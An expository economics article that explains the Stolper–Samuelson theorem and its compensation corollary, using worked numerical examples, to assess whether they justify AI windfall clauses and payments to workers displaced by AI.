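# Does the Stolper–Samuelson theorem support windfall clauses and compensation for workers displaced by AI?

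## The 1941 theorem and the compensation argument built on it

The Stolper–Samuelson theorem, from international trade theory, describes how changes in the prices of goods affect the incomes of the people who produce them. Wolfgang Stolper and Paul Samuelson proved it in *Protection and Real Wages* (1941) for an economy with two goods and two factors of production (inputs such as labour, capital or land, whose owners are paid for their use). When the relative price of one good falls, the factor used intensively to make it loses real income and the other factor gains. If cheap imports push down the price of goods that take a lot of labour to make, every worker in the country can have a lower real wage (what the wage will buy), including workers in industries that never faced a foreign competitor.

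At the end of their paper, Stolper and Samuelson added that the gaining factor gains more than the losing factor loses, so the winners can always compensate the losers and still come out ahead. This compensation corollary appeals to people thinking about AI because, if AI does to workers what cheap imports do in the theorem, the economy has enough money to compensate them, and the remaining task is to collect it and pay it out.

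Windfall clauses and displacement compensation both fit that description. Under a windfall clause, an AI firm commits to give away part of its profits if they become extraordinarily large. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) suggested a threshold of around 1% of world economic output and listed compensation for people who lose their jobs to technology among the uses of the money. Displacement compensation is a payment to workers who lose jobs or wages to a change such as AI. A government or a fund might pay it in cash or as a top-up to the lower wage of a new job.

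### The question Stolper and Samuelson answered

Economists before 1941 accepted that free trade could hurt some people. Stolper and Samuelson quoted an example from the economist M. C. Samuelson, in which a US ban on raw silk imports would enrich the owners of land suited to mulberry trees and any workers who knew only how to care for silkworms. Lifting the ban would hurt the same people. But most economists doubted that trade could hurt a factor of production as large and versatile as labour.

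Frank Taussig, a leading American trade economist of the time, argued that wages depend on the productivity of industry at large, so removing a tariff might lower money wages but would lower prices more, raising real wages. Gottfried Haberler argued that labour is the least specific of all factors, meaning that it moves most easily between industries. Displaced workers would therefore find other jobs, and workers as a class would have "nothing to fear from international trade" once enough time had passed. He allowed an exception where the protected industry uses labour heavily, but thought it unlikely to matter. Jacob Viner, the historian of trade theory, saw no grounds for calling that case improbable.

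The Swedish economist Bertil Ohlin had meanwhile set out a theory that conflicted with Taussig and Haberler's view. In Ohlin's account, countries export goods that use much of their abundant factors and import goods that use much of their scarce ones. Trade therefore raises demand for the abundant factor and lowers it for the scarce one, whether or not the scarce factor can move between industries. According to Irwin's *Ohlin Versus Stolper-Samuelson?* (2000), the 1941 paper began when Stolper asked Samuelson how Taussig and Haberler could be right about labour if Ohlin's theory meant that free trade must hurt the scarce factor. Ohlin himself had not drawn that conclusion. He worked with three factors (land, labour and capital) and doubted that tariffs had raised workers' living standards in most countries, though he thought American labour might be an exception.

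Stolper and Samuelson considered one country that makes wheat and watches with labour and capital and is too small to influence world prices. The total amounts of both factors are fixed, everyone has work, both factors move freely between industries, firms compete, and production has constant returns to scale, so doubling all inputs doubles output. Watches need more labour per unit of capital than wheat does. Trade makes watches cheaper relative to wheat, so watchmaking shrinks. It releases more workers per unit of capital than wheat growers will hire at the old wage, so the wage has to fall until both industries use more workers per unit of capital. Each worker in both industries then has less capital to work with, so an extra worker adds less output.

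It follows that trade "necessarily lowers the real wage of the scarce factor", whichever good one measures the wage in. This refutes Taussig's reply. If a day's work buys less wheat and fewer watches, the worker is worse off whatever he or she likes to buy, and cheaper imports cannot make up for the loss.

Stolper and Samuelson acknowledged the limits of their result. They compared two long-run positions and ignored the transition between them. If trade eliminates one of the two industries, the effect on the real wage becomes indeterminate. They also conceded that three or more factors "seriously modify the inevitability of our conclusions". Later economists have tried to extend the theorem to many goods and factors, and Jones (2018), in a history of the idea also titled *Protection and Real Wages*, describes the results of these attempts as qualified.

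### What the closing passage claims

Stolper and Samuelson showed that free trade can lower the wages of a whole working class, and they admitted "a grain of truth" in the old argument that tariffs protect workers from cheap foreign labour. They then tried to limit how far their result supported protection. They pointed out that American workers would not gain from cutting off trade with the tropics, because land fit for coffee, rubber and bananas is even scarcer in the United States than labour is. In the final paragraph of their paper, they denied that their argument gave the protectionist any "political ammunition" at all.

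Stolper and Samuelson argue that, if one can disregard effects on the terms of trade (the price of a country's exports relative to the price of its imports), the harm that free trade does to one factor is "necessarily less than the gain to the other". They conclude that it is always possible to "bribe the suffering factor by subsidy or other redistributive ..." and leave every factor better off than without trade.

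In this passage, Stolper and Samuelson did not estimate the bribe, identify the taxes that would fund it, or write that a government should pay it. They also did not prove the claim there. The theorem shows whether each factor's income rises or falls, but comparing the gain with the loss requires a separate argument about national income as a whole. For that argument, they relied on a footnote citing Viner and an article Samuelson had published two years earlier.

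The earlier article's conclusion is narrower than the 1941 passage might suggest. In *The Gains from International Trade*, Samuelson (1939) set out to show that some trade is better than no trade. He expressly denied that anyone could rigorously prove that free trade is better for a country than every other kind of trade. A large country can sometimes gain by restricting its trade, because the restriction makes its imports cheaper or its exports more expensive, and it would lose that gain by moving to free trade. The condition about the terms of trade excludes this case, as does the 1941 paper's earlier assumption that the country is small.

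Samuelson returned to the condition six decades later, in *Where Ricardo and Mill Rebut and Confirm Arguments of Mainstream Economists Supporting Globalization* (2004). He complained that many economists told the public that the American winners from globalisation must gain enough to compensate the American losers. He called this "dead wrong" and gave a counterexample. Trade with China first doubles American real income per head, from 0.5 to 1.0 on his index. Then Chinese productivity rises sixteenfold in the good that America had been exporting. China now has no reason to buy it, so trade stops and American income falls back to 0.5. Because the country as a whole has lost, redistributing income within it cannot restore everyone to their earlier position. A country would be in the same position if AI allowed its customers to make its exports for themselves.

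### Compensation that could be paid and compensation that is

A change is a Pareto improvement if it makes someone better off and no one worse off. It is a potential Pareto improvement if the winners could compensate the losers and still gain, whether or not they do. For example, a change that gives the owners of capital 100 and costs workers 60 is a potential Pareto improvement. If the owners then pay the workers 70, the owners keep 30, the workers end up 10 ahead, and the change and the payment together make an actual Pareto improvement. These figures add up because the 70 is a lump-sum transfer, meaning a tax or payment whose size does not depend on anything the person does. Nobody works or invests less to avoid it, and the workers receive everything the owners pay.

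The idea of judging policies by whether the winners could compensate the losers took its modern form just before Stolper and Samuelson wrote. Lionel Robbins had argued that there is no scientific way to compare one person's satisfaction with another's, which raised doubts about whether economists could recommend anything. Roy Harrod applied the argument to the 1846 repeal of the Corn Laws, the British tariffs on grain, which hurt landlords and helped people who bought bread. According to the encyclopedia article *Welfare Economics*, Harrod held that one could call repeal a gain for the community only by treating all those people as in some sense equal. Nicholas Kaldor replied in 1939 that no such comparison was necessary. It was enough that the rest of the community could compensate the landlords in full and still be better off. He considered whether to actually compensate them a political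 question outside the economist's competence.

Hicks (1939), in *The Foundations of Welfare Economics*, adopted the same criterion, now called the Kaldor–Hicks test, but was more troubled that losers went uncompensated. He observed that reforms usually go through amid a clash of interests, so the losers get nothing, and that progress has left "a roll of victims" long enough to discredit even good policies. He urged economists to consider every reform together with some measure of compensation. He also expected almost any such measure to affect production, and wanted any loss counted before anyone approved the reform.

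Hicks did not think the losers always deserved payment, and one of his footnotes is awkward for the argument that workers displaced by AI should be compensated. He noted that a hard-headed person may tell the losers they ought to have allowed for the risk. He thought this reply was "probably" decisive for ordinary changes that raise productivity, such as inventions. AI may not be ordinary in his sense, since it is hard to see how a translator or illustrator who chose the trade in 2010 could have allowed for it. Still, an economist can accept the Kaldor–Hicks test without accepting that people who lose to a new technology have a claim on the winners.

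The usual objection to the test is that compensation helps no one unless it is paid. Glick and Lozada (2025), in *The Flawed Welfare Foundations of Pro-Free Trade Arguments*, compare unpaid compensation to taking a car from a dealer without paying. Taking the car and paying for it may benefit both sides, but it does not follow that taking it without paying does. They read the last two sentences of the 1941 paper as an endorsement of the test. That reading is fair, since the possibility of a bribe answers the protectionist only if possible compensation is enough. A worker whose wage has fallen and who expects no bribe still has a reason to want the tariff.

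Vilfredo Pareto, after whom economists named these criteria, would have sided with the worker. Kemp and Pezanis-Christou (1999) document his view in 1894 that compensation should count in policy only if it is actually paid. Samuelson himself came to have doubts, and in a 2005 interview that Glick and Lozada quote, he found "a great ambiguity" in whether a capacity to compensate matters when no payment follows. He was also pessimistic about whether losers would be compensated. In remarks that appear in The Nation's *Defunct Economists*, he recalled Marie Antoinette's advice to eat cake and added that "history records no transfer of sugar and flour for her peasant subjects".

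This objection applies to using the corollary to defend a change without compensating the losers, not to windfall clauses or displacement compensation, which are proposals to pay. If anything, it gives supporters of these proposals a reason to insist on a binding commitment before the gains arrive. But they then have to show that a particular payment reaches particular people, and the 1941 passage does not help with that.

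### Scitovsky's paradox

Tibor Scitovsky raised a more technical difficulty in a note in the same issue of the *Review of Economic Studies* as the Stolper–Samuelson paper. He showed that the Kaldor–Hicks test can approve a change and then, once the change has happened, approve its reversal. In a made-up example, Adam would swap two bottles of wine for one loaf of bread, and Eve would swap two loaves for one bottle. A change cuts the supply of bread from ten loaves to five and raises the supply of wine from five bottles to ten.

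| Situation | Adam has | Eve has |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 5 loaves | 5 loaves, 5 bottles |
| New | 5 loaves, 5 bottles | 5 bottles |
| New, if Adam gives Eve 3 bottles | 5 loaves, 2 bottles | 8 bottles |
| Old, if Eve gives Adam 3 loaves | 8 loaves | 2 loaves, 5 bottles |

Adam gains five bottles from the change and Eve loses five loaves. Adam could give Eve three bottles, worth six loaves to her, and still have two bottles more than before, so the change passes the test. If Adam gives Eve nothing and someone then proposes going back, Eve would gain five loaves and Adam would lose five bottles. Eve could give him three loaves, worth six bottles to him, and still have two loaves more than in the new situation, so going back also passes the test.

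Scitovsky's remedy was to approve a change only if it passes the test and its reversal fails. Samuelson found even this too weak in 1950, as the entry *Kaldor-Hicks compensation* in The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law explains. He wanted to compare every distribution society could reach in one situation with every distribution it could reach in the other. Lawyers and philosophers have since used the paradox to attack cost-benefit analysis in general. *Scitovsky Reversals and Practical Benefit-Cost Analysis* traces this criticism back to at least 1980.

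The paradox does not arise in the 1941 comparison under its own assumptions. A small country that trades at fixed world prices can still consume any combination of goods it could have made for itself, and some it could not. It can therefore match or improve on any division of goods it could arrange without trade, so a return to isolation can never pass the test. In the bread and wine example, neither situation has this advantage over the other.

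People who apply the corollary to AI rarely have such a clean comparison, and they usually measure gains and losses in money, which can also mislead them. Robin Boadway showed in 1974, in an example that The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law describes, that the winners' gains in money can exceed the losers' losses even when the economy has only moved between two efficient divisions of the same goods. The winners then cannot compensate the losers, because there is nothing extra to pay them with. This problem arises when relative prices change, which is the kind of change the Stolper–Samuelson theorem is about.

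### The argument for the two AI policies

Someone who wants to rest windfall clauses and displacement compensation on the 1941 paper needs four premises.

1. AI lowers the return to labour, so that workers' real wages fall. The theorem delivers this for a change in the relative prices of goods. One has to check whether AI acts like such a change or like a new technology, a case that Stolper and Samuelson set apart in a footnote, and then whether wages are falling in practice, and whose.

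2. The owners of other factors gain more than workers lose. This calls for a derivation of both amounts under the 1941 assumptions. It then calls for a look at economies where those assumptions fail because large firms have lower costs, or face little competition, or because people who lose their jobs stay unemployed.

3. A transfer can therefore make everyone better off. To check this one needs the size of the payment that would leave displaced workers no worse off, and an estimate of how much of the gain disappears when a government raises the money with taxes that change behaviour, since it has few lump-sum taxes to use.

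4. Windfall clauses and displacement compensation are that transfer. For the clause, the check is whether it takes enough money, early enough, from the people who gain. For the compensation, it is whether the payments reach the people who lose, in proportion to what they lost.

A person could accept all four premises and still decline to pay compensation, because the premises concern what is possible. To conclude what AI firms or governments ought to do, we also need a moral principle, such as that nobody should end up poorer through a change that makes others rich. Samuelson acknowledged in the 2005 interview that an ethical conclusion requires an ethical premise from outside.

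## Working out who gains, who loses and whether the gain is larger

Checking whether the winners from a price change could compensate the losers requires knowing how much the change moves the wage and the return to capital, and the net effect of those movements on the whole country. The economy in the 1941 paper is simple enough to work out both by hand.

### The assumptions and an example

Each of the assumptions that Stolper and Samuelson made does some work in the calculation.

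- With two goods and two factors, the prices of the goods are enough to determine the wage and the return to capital.
- Both factors move freely between the industries, so a worker earns the same wage in either one.
- Constant returns and competition make the price of a good equal to what its maker pays for labour and capital, with no profit left over.
- The total amounts of both factors are fixed and everyone has work, so workers who leave watchmaking have to find work growing wheat, at whatever wage makes the growers willing to hire them.
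- The country goes on making both goods, so the price of each must still match its cost.
- The country is too small to affect world prices, so one can take the change in prices as given.

Suppose the country has 100 workers and 100 machines, which stand for its capital. Each worker earns $50 a day, and each machine earns its owner $50 a day. Watchmakers use 75 workers and 25 machines, and wheat growers use 25 workers and 75 machines. Each industry's output is worth $5,000 a day. Wages make up three quarters of the cost of a watch and one quarter of the cost of wheat. The world price of watches now falls by 10%, and the price of wheat stays the same.

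### Why capital per worker falls in both industries

In the example, watchmaking releases three workers with every machine, but at the old wage wheat growing employs only a third of a worker per machine. The wage has to fall until both industries use enough extra workers per machine to employ the remaining two and two thirds.

Capital per worker falls in both industries even though the country has as many workers and machines as before. Stolper and Samuelson called this result "somewhat paradoxical" and explained that the country's overall ratio is an average of the two industries' ratios, weighted by how many workers each employs. Because workers have moved into the industry that uses more machines per worker, that industry's ratio now has more weight, which keeps the average unchanged while both ratios fall.

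To put numbers on this, we can make the simple assumption that when prices change, firms keep spending the same fractions of their costs on labour and capital, and households keep spending the same fractions of their incomes on each good. With these constant shares, watchmaking shrinks to about 66 workers and 18 machines, and wheat growing expands to 34 workers and 82 machines. Machines per worker fall from 0.33 to 0.27 in watchmaking and from 3 to 2.4 in wheat growing, while the totals stay at 100 workers and 100 machines.

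Because of this fall in both industries, Stolper and Samuelson did not need a price index, an average of prices that gives more weight to the goods people spend more on. Earlier economists had assumed that one was necessary. Viner, for example, thought that workers in protected industries might still gain from free trade if they bought enough of the goods that became cheaper. On that view, nobody could tell whether workers gained without knowing what they bought.

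Stolper and Samuelson get around this by starting from how firms hire. A firm takes on workers until one more would add only enough output to cover the wage. A watchmaker's wage, measured in watches, is therefore the number of watches that an extra worker adds. With fewer machines per worker, an extra worker adds fewer watches or less wheat. Since workers earn the same wage in both industries, that wage buys less of both goods, so we can tell that workers are worse off without knowing which good they prefer.

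### How far the wage falls

Jones (1965), in *The Structure of Simple General Equilibrium Models*, calculated the size of these changes from the condition that firms make no profit. If the price of a good falls by 10%, the cost of making a unit must also fall by 10%. That cost depends on the wage, the return to capital, and how much labour and capital the firm uses per unit.

Jones showed that, for small changes, the adjustments in how much labour and capital the firm uses cancel out. A firm that is already producing as cheaply as it can has nothing to gain from swapping a little labour for a little capital, so a small swap leaves its cost almost unchanged. In each industry, what remains is:

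labour's share of cost × % change in the wage + capital's share of cost × % change in the return to capital = % change in the price of the good

For the two goods in the example, this gives:

- Watches: 3/4 × change in wage + 1/4 × change in return to capital = −10%
- Wheat: 1/4 × change in wage + 3/4 × change in return to capital = 0

In the wheat equation, the percentage rise in the return to capital must be a third of the percentage fall in the wage. Substituting this into the watch equation shows that the wage falls by 15% and the return to capital rises by 5%.

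We can check the answer in dollars. A watch that used to sell for $100 took $75 of labour and $25 of capital. After the change, the same labour costs $63.75 and the same capital costs $26.25, which add up to the new price of $90. Wheat worth $100 took $25 of labour and $75 of capital. These now cost $21.25 and $78.75, which still add up to $100.

The wage has fallen by 15%, more than the 10% fall in the price of watches, and the return to capital has risen by 5% while the price of wheat has not changed. Jones called this the magnification effect. It occurs because the change in each good's price is an average of the changes in the wage and the return to capital, so it must lie between them. Rodrik (2017), in *Populism and the Economics of Globalization*, used the same reasoning to show that, with any number of factors, at least one must lose as long as the country still makes the imported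 good, though that factor need not be labour.

The effect is stronger when labour's share of cost is more similar in the two industries. The gap between the percentage changes in the wage and the return to capital equals the gap between the two percentage price changes divided by the difference in labour's share. In the example, that is 10% divided by one half, or 20 percentage points. If labour's share were 60% in watches and 40% in wheat, the gap would be 50 points, with the wage falling by 30% and the return to capital rising by 20%.

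The wage would not fall that far, because this second country would stop making watches first, which would break one of the assumptions. Industries with similar costs can easily take over each other's workers and machines, so a small price change shifts a lot of production between them. With constant shares, watchmaking would end once the price of watches had fallen by about 8%, when the wage would be down by about 22%.

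All of this takes the methods of production as given. A new technology changes how much labour and capital a unit of output requires, so the cancellation Jones relied on no longer holds.

### Comparing the gain with the loss

In the example, workers and capital owners each start with half of national income. Workers lose 15% of their half, or 7.5% of national income, and capital owners gain 5% of theirs, or 2.5%. National income, measured in money, falls by 5% because half of what the country produces now sells for 10% less.

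However, watches have also become cheaper, which helps people more if they buy more watches. Suppose everyone spends 60% of their income on watches. The country then uses more watches than it makes and imports the difference, which is worth 10% of national income. The cost of living falls by 6%. Workers' real income falls by 9% and capital owners' real income rises by 11%. Workers' loss equals 4.5% of national income and capital owners' gain equals 5.5%, so capital owners could compensate workers in full with 82% of their gain.

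Now suppose people spend only 40% of their income on watches, and the country exports the watches it doesn't use. Its cost of living falls by only 4%, so workers lose 5.5% of national income and capital owners gain 4.5%. Even if capital owners gave workers their entire gain, workers would still be worse off than before.

| | Watches are 60% of spending | Watches are 50% of spending | Watches are 40% of spending |
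|---|---|---|---|
| Trade in watches, % of national income | imports of 10 | none | exports of 10 |
| Fall in the cost of living | 6% | 5% | 4% |
| Workers, % of national income | −4.5 | −5.0 | −5.5 |
| Capital owners, % of national income | +5.5 | +5.0 | +4.5 |
| Whole country, % of national income | +1.0 | 0 | −1.0 |

In all three columns, the wage falls by 15% and the return to capital rises by 5%. The columns differ because of trade. When a watch is made and sold within the country, the seller loses what the buyer saves, so the country as a whole neither gains nor loses. The country gains 10% of the value of the watches it imports, or loses 10% of the value of those it exports. If workers and capital owners bought different goods, the gains and losses would be split differently between them, but the country's total would stay the same.

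These figures are first-order approximations. They add and subtract percentages and ignore how production and spending shift in response to the new prices. With constant shares, the exact calculation gives a 14.6% fall in the wage and a 5.4% rise in the return to capital. The importing country gains 1.6% of national income rather than 1%, and compensation takes 74% of the capital owners' gain rather than 82%. The exporting country loses 0.5% rather than 1%, so full compensation is still impossible there.

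### The proof that trade enlarges what a country can consume

The argument in Samuelson's 1939 article works for any number of goods and factors and does not depend on an example like this one. The lecture notes *14.581 International Trade* (MIT OpenCourseWare, 2013) give a modern version.

A country that does not trade consumes exactly what it makes. When it opens to trade, its firms face world prices, but they can still make the same goods as before. Competing firms choose the output that is worth most at the prices they face, so at world prices the new output must be worth at least as much as the old output would be. The value of the new output is the country's income, so the country can afford everything it used to consume. It buys something else only if it prefers to.

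The extra comes from workers and machines moving between industries. Suppose the country in the watch example starts without trade, and people spend half their income on each good. It then opens to trade, and watches are 10% cheaper abroad. The goods it used to consume cost 100 before and cost 95 now. If firms kept making the same goods as before, national income would also be 95, and nothing would be left over. But some workers and machines move from watches to wheat, and with constant shares national income comes to 95.4, which is 0.4 more than the old goods cost.

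Individual households can still lose. Samuelson wrote, in a passage reproduced in the lecture slides *Why the quotation marks?* (2018), that trade may leave a person worse off by raising the prices of what they mainly buy. The proof deals with this by giving each household a lump-sum transfer that lets it buy exactly what it bought before.

In the example, the goods workers used to buy cost 50 and now cost 47.5. Workers' wages are now 42.7, so they need 4.8 more to buy the same goods. Capital owners used to buy the same goods and now receive 52.7, so they can give up 5.2 and still buy them. After the owners pay the workers 4.8, there is 0.4 left to share. Workers can then buy everything they bought before, and because watches are now cheaper relative to wheat, they may find a combination they like better.

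To set such transfers, a government would have to know what every household bought before the change, which is a great deal to ask, according to the lecture notes. The notes also contain a proof of a version that uses taxes on goods and factors instead of lump-sum transfers, which also requires detailed information.

The two results from 1941 therefore depend on different assumptions. With three or more factors, free trade may not lower the real wage of the scarce factor, but the proof that the winners could compensate the losers still holds. That proof requires competition, no increasing returns and no other market distortions.

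### What the condition about the terms of trade does

The proof compares trade with no trade, but most countries that AI affects will be trading both before and after prices change.

The argument extends to a country that already trades, as long as its terms of trade have not worsened. Such a country consumes what it makes, plus its imports and minus its exports. After world prices change, it can still make what it made before, so it can still afford its old consumption as long as its old exports would pay for its old imports at the new prices. This explains the condition on the terms of trade that Stolper and Samuelson attached to their claim.

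In the example where people spend 60% of their income on watches, the country used to exchange wheat worth 10 for watches worth 10. The same watches now cost 9, so it has 1 to spare. In the example where they spend 40%, it used to exchange watches worth 10 for wheat worth 10. Those watches now sell for 9, so it is 1 short of what it needs to buy the same wheat.

The condition is enough to guarantee a gain, but a country can sometimes gain without it. As the price of watches falls, the watch exporter moves workers and machines into wheat. With constant shares, after a fall of 10% it makes about as many watches as it uses and hardly trades. It has then lost what it used to gain from trade, as America does in Samuelson's 2004 counterexample. If the price kept falling, the country would start to import watches, and after a total fall of about 18% its real income would return to its original level.

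Whether the gains from AI exceed the losses can therefore differ from country to country, even when prices fall by the same amount. If AI lowers the world price of translation or call-centre work, countries that buy these services are like the watch importer, and countries that sell them are like the watch exporter. The winners in a selling country may not gain enough to compensate its workers in full, and the country would then need money from abroad.

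### Removing a tariff

Stolper and Samuelson were writing about tariffs. When a small country removes a tariff on watches, the domestic price falls, the world price stays the same, and the government loses the tariff revenue.

Suppose a watch costs $90 on the world market and a $10 tariff raises its price at home to $100. The country again imports watches worth 10% of national income at domestic prices, so the tariff brings in about 1% of national income. When the government removes the tariff, workers lose 4.5% of national income and capital owners gain 5.5%, as in the earlier example. But the treasury loses the 1% it was collecting, so the country as a whole gains nothing. The extra 1% came from foreign sellers charging less in the earlier example, but here it comes from the government's lost tax revenue.

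The country still gains, by an amount that the first-order approximation leaves out. Without the tariff, it imports more watches. The first additional watch costs $90 and replaces one that cost almost $100 to make at home, which saves nearly $10. The last replaces one that cost barely more than $90 to make, so it saves almost nothing. The average saving is about $5. On a graph of imports against price, the total saving is the area of a triangle, equal to half the fall in price times the increase in imports.

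With constant shares, imports roughly double, and the triangle is worth about 0.5% of national income. Capital owners gain 6.1% of national income. If they pay workers 4.6% and replace the 1% that the treasury loses, they keep 0.5%. If imports rose by only a fifth, the triangle would be worth 0.1%.

The 1941 claim therefore holds for the removal of a tariff. *The Political Economy of Protection*, a textbook chapter, likewise puts the best tariff at zero for a country that cannot influence world prices, and warns against mistaking lost revenue for lost real income. But full compensation uses up nearly all of the capital owners' gain, so little can be lost to waste or error in collecting and paying the money.

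Rodrik simulated tariff cuts in a similar model with two factors, low-skilled and high-skilled labour. In the model, imports equal a quarter of national income, and a 1% fall in their price raises the quantity imported by 2%.

| Tariff removed | Change in real wages of low-skilled workers | Change in national income |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | −19.4% | +4.00% |
| 20% | −10.6% | +1.00% |
| 10% | −5.6% | +0.25% |
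| 3% | −1.7% | +0.02% |

If the tariff being removed is half as large, low-skilled workers lose roughly half as much, but national income gains only a quarter as much, because both sides of the triangle halve. Rodrik divided the percentage change in wages by the percentage change in national income and got ratios of about 5 for a 40% tariff, 22 for a 10% tariff and 77 for a 3% tariff. These ratios overstate how many dollars low-skilled workers lose for each dollar of national gain, because their wages are only part of national income. If they earned half of national income, the ratio in dollars for a 10% tariff would be about 11.

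In *A Primer on Trade and Inequality*, Rodrik (2021) defined a clearer measure, the number of dollars that move between groups for each dollar of net gain. In the watch example, counting the treasury as one of the groups, about $10 moves between them for each $1 the country gains.

Actual trade agreements can produce small net gains too. Rodrik cites an estimate by Lorenzo Caliendo and Fernando Parro that NAFTA, the 1994 agreement between the United States, Canada and Mexico, raised US welfare by 0.08%. Half of that gain came from better terms of trade, so it was a transfer from other countries, mainly Mexico and Canada.

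By the same arithmetic, compensation is easier when the price change is large. With constant shares, compensation takes 74% of the capital owners' gain if the world price of imported watches falls by 10%, but only 49% if it falls by 40%. The argument that AI will produce enough to compensate the losers is therefore stronger for very large falls in the prices of a country's imports than for small ones.

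### When capital cannot move between industries

The calculation so far assumes that a machine used to make watches can be switched to growing wheat. In practice that would take years, as owners let old machines wear out and buy different ones. The specific-factors model describes the period before this happens, when workers can change industries but each machine is useful only in the industry it was built for.

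When the price of watches falls, workers leave watchmaking for wheat growing. Those who stay have more machines each, so an extra worker adds more watches than before. Wheat workers have fewer machines each, so an extra worker adds less wheat. The wage now buys more watches and less wheat, so whether workers are better off depends on what they buy. Neary's encyclopedia entry *Stolper-Samuelson Theorem* calls the effect on the real return of the mobile factor, here the workers, ambiguous.

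In the example, again with constant shares and a 10% fall in the world price of watches, the wage falls by 9% rather than 15%. Owners of watchmaking machines lose 13% of their income, and owners of wheat machines gain 3%. If people spend 60% of their income on watches, the real wage falls by 3%. Only a worker who spent more than 90% on watches would gain.

Workers lose 1.5% of national income, owners of watchmaking machines lose 0.9%, and owners of wheat machines gain 3.4%. The country gains 1%, as it did when machines could move, because to a first approximation its gain depends only on how much it imports. The winners can still compensate the losers, but the losers now include some owners of capital.

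Workers can be tied to an industry too. *The Political Economy of Protection* gives the example of a car worker trained in tasks that are of little use elsewhere. Like the income of someone who owns a watchmaking machine, this worker's income can fall by a larger percentage than the price of the product, while a worker with general skills loses less.

Neary treats this model as a description of the short run. Over time, capital moves to the industry where it earns more, and the Stolper–Samuelson result holds again. In the example, the drop in the wage widens from 9% to 15%, while the former owners of watchmaking machines go from losing to gaining. Basing compensation on the first year's losses would underpay workers and pay some capital owners who later gain.

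### When the country stops making one of the goods

If the price of watches falls far enough, the country stops making them. In the example, with mobile machines and constant shares, this happens once the price has fallen by about 42%. By then the wage buys 56% less wheat and 24% fewer watches than at the start.

From then on, cheaper watches do not lower the wage, because all the workers grow wheat and what an extra worker adds to the wheat harvest does not depend on the price of watches. A further fall in the price lets everyone buy more watches with the same income. Dutt (2025) likewise says in *The Stolper-Samuelson Theorem and Its Applications* that cheaper imports of goods a country does not produce benefit consumers without changing what labour or capital earns.

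Whether workers gain overall depends on how far the price of watches falls and what the workers buy, which is why Stolper and Samuelson called this case indeterminate. A worker who spends 60% of the wage on watches regains the original standard of living once watches are about 75% cheaper than at the start. A worker who buys only wheat remains 56% worse off, however cheap watches become.

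## Deciding whether AI acts as a price change or a new technology

In the watch example, the price of watches fell while the country's firms kept making watches and wheat by the same methods, whereas AI changes the methods. Stolper and Samuelson distinguished trade from changes in method in a footnote answering Haberler, who had compared the effects of trade with those of an invention. They thought that trade has definite effects, but that an invention shifts the production function (the relation between the labour and capital a firm uses and the output it gets), so "no inferences concerning the new marginal productivity relationships are possible".

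In Stolper and Samuelson's proof, an extra worker adds less output because each worker has fewer machines. This follows only if production methods stay the same. If wheat growers also get a better method, an extra worker may add more wheat than before, even with fewer machines per worker.

The economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (2017) that globalisation can itself count as a change in technology. A country that sells wheat abroad and buys watches with the proceeds has in effect found a new way to turn wheat into watches. For a rich country trading with poorer ones, the new method is labour-saving, meaning that firms want fewer workers at any given wage.

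These two views are compatible. Korinek and Stiglitz describe what a country as a whole can consume, which both trade and inventions can enlarge. The 1941 footnote is about what an extra worker adds to output in each industry, which an invention changes directly and trade does not. To find out how AI affects wages, one has to specify the invention and work through its consequences.

### Higher productivity at fixed world prices

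Suppose AI lets wheat growers, the heavier users of capital, produce 10% more from the same workers and machines. The country is too small for this to change world prices.

Jones showed that an improvement like this enters the equations for wages and the return to capital exactly as a subsidy to the industry would. Workers and machines that used to produce wheat worth $100 now produce wheat worth $110, so competing growers end up paying out 10% more for them:

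- Watches: 3/4 × change in wage + 1/4 × change in return to capital = 0
- Wheat: 1/4 × change in wage + 3/4 × change in return to capital = +10%

The wage falls by 5% and the return to capital rises by 15%. At the old wage and return to capital, growing wheat has become very profitable, so growers expand and bid for machines. Watchmakers have to pay more for machines too, but a watch still sells for $100, so they can stay in business only if wages fall. The labour in a watch now costs $71.25 instead of $75, and the capital $28.75 instead of $25.

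Since neither price has changed, the wage buys 5% less of both goods. Workers lose 2.5% of national income, capital owners gain 7.5%, and the country gains 5%. These are again first-order approximations. In the exact calculation with constant shares, the wage falls by 4.7% and the return to capital rises by 15.4%.

So far AI looks much like the price change in the theorem. But if the same 10% improvement comes in watchmaking, which is labour-intensive, the effects reverse, so the wage rises by 15% and the return to capital falls by 5%.

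### The same improvement when prices respond

Now suppose the country does not trade, and people always spend half their income on wheat and half on watches. Wheat growers again become 10% more productive. Because people spend the same amount on wheat as before, the extra wheat sells only if the price of wheat falls by about 10%. The growers' revenue is unchanged, so they have no reason to hire more workers or machines, and the wage does not fall.

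A day's work buys as many watches as before and 10% more wheat. The cost of living falls by 5%, so workers and capital owners both gain 5%. The country gains as much as it did at fixed world prices, but this time nobody loses. Under the Stolper–Samuelson theorem, by contrast, a price change always makes either workers or capital owners worse off.

In Baldwin, Haaland and Venables (2021), in *Jobs and technology in general equilibrium*, a single equation covers both cases. For the two goods here, it says:

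% change in the wage − % change in the return to capital = (% change in the price of watches relative to wheat + cost saving in watches − cost saving in wheat) ÷ difference in labour's share of cost

At fixed world prices, the right-hand side is (0 + 0 − 10%) ÷ 1/2, or −20 percentage points. In the closed economy, watches become 10% more expensive relative to wheat, so the price change cancels the cost saving and the gap is zero.

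Between these extremes, the outcome depends on how readily buyers switch to wheat when it gets cheaper. The table below applies the equations of Baldwin and colleagues to the closed economy, assuming that cost shares are constant and that people initially spend half their income on each good. The first column shows the percentage rise in the quantity of wheat bought relative to watches for each 1% fall in wheat's relative price.

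| Response of buyers to a 1% fall in price | Fall in the relative price of wheat | Change in the real wage | Change in the real return to capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 11.4% | +6.4% | +3.6% |
| 1% | 10% | +5% | +5% |
| 2% | 8% | +3% | +7% |
| 5% | 5% | 0 | +10% |
| Unlimited | 0 | −5% | +15% |

The last row gives the same result as the small country at fixed world prices, because a small country can sell any amount of wheat without lowering the price. In this example, real wages fall only if buyers respond very strongly.

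### Countries that adopt AI and countries that do not

Economists in the 1990s faced this problem when explaining why the pay gap between skilled and unskilled workers was growing. Krugman (1995), in *Growing World Trade*, described two ways to model technology's effect. Edward Leamer, as Krugman read him, modelled a new technology arriving in one country that takes world prices as given, whereas most of those who blamed technology for inequality had in mind one arriving at once in many countries that together form a nearly closed economy. Krugman warned that the two approaches can give "radically different predictions".

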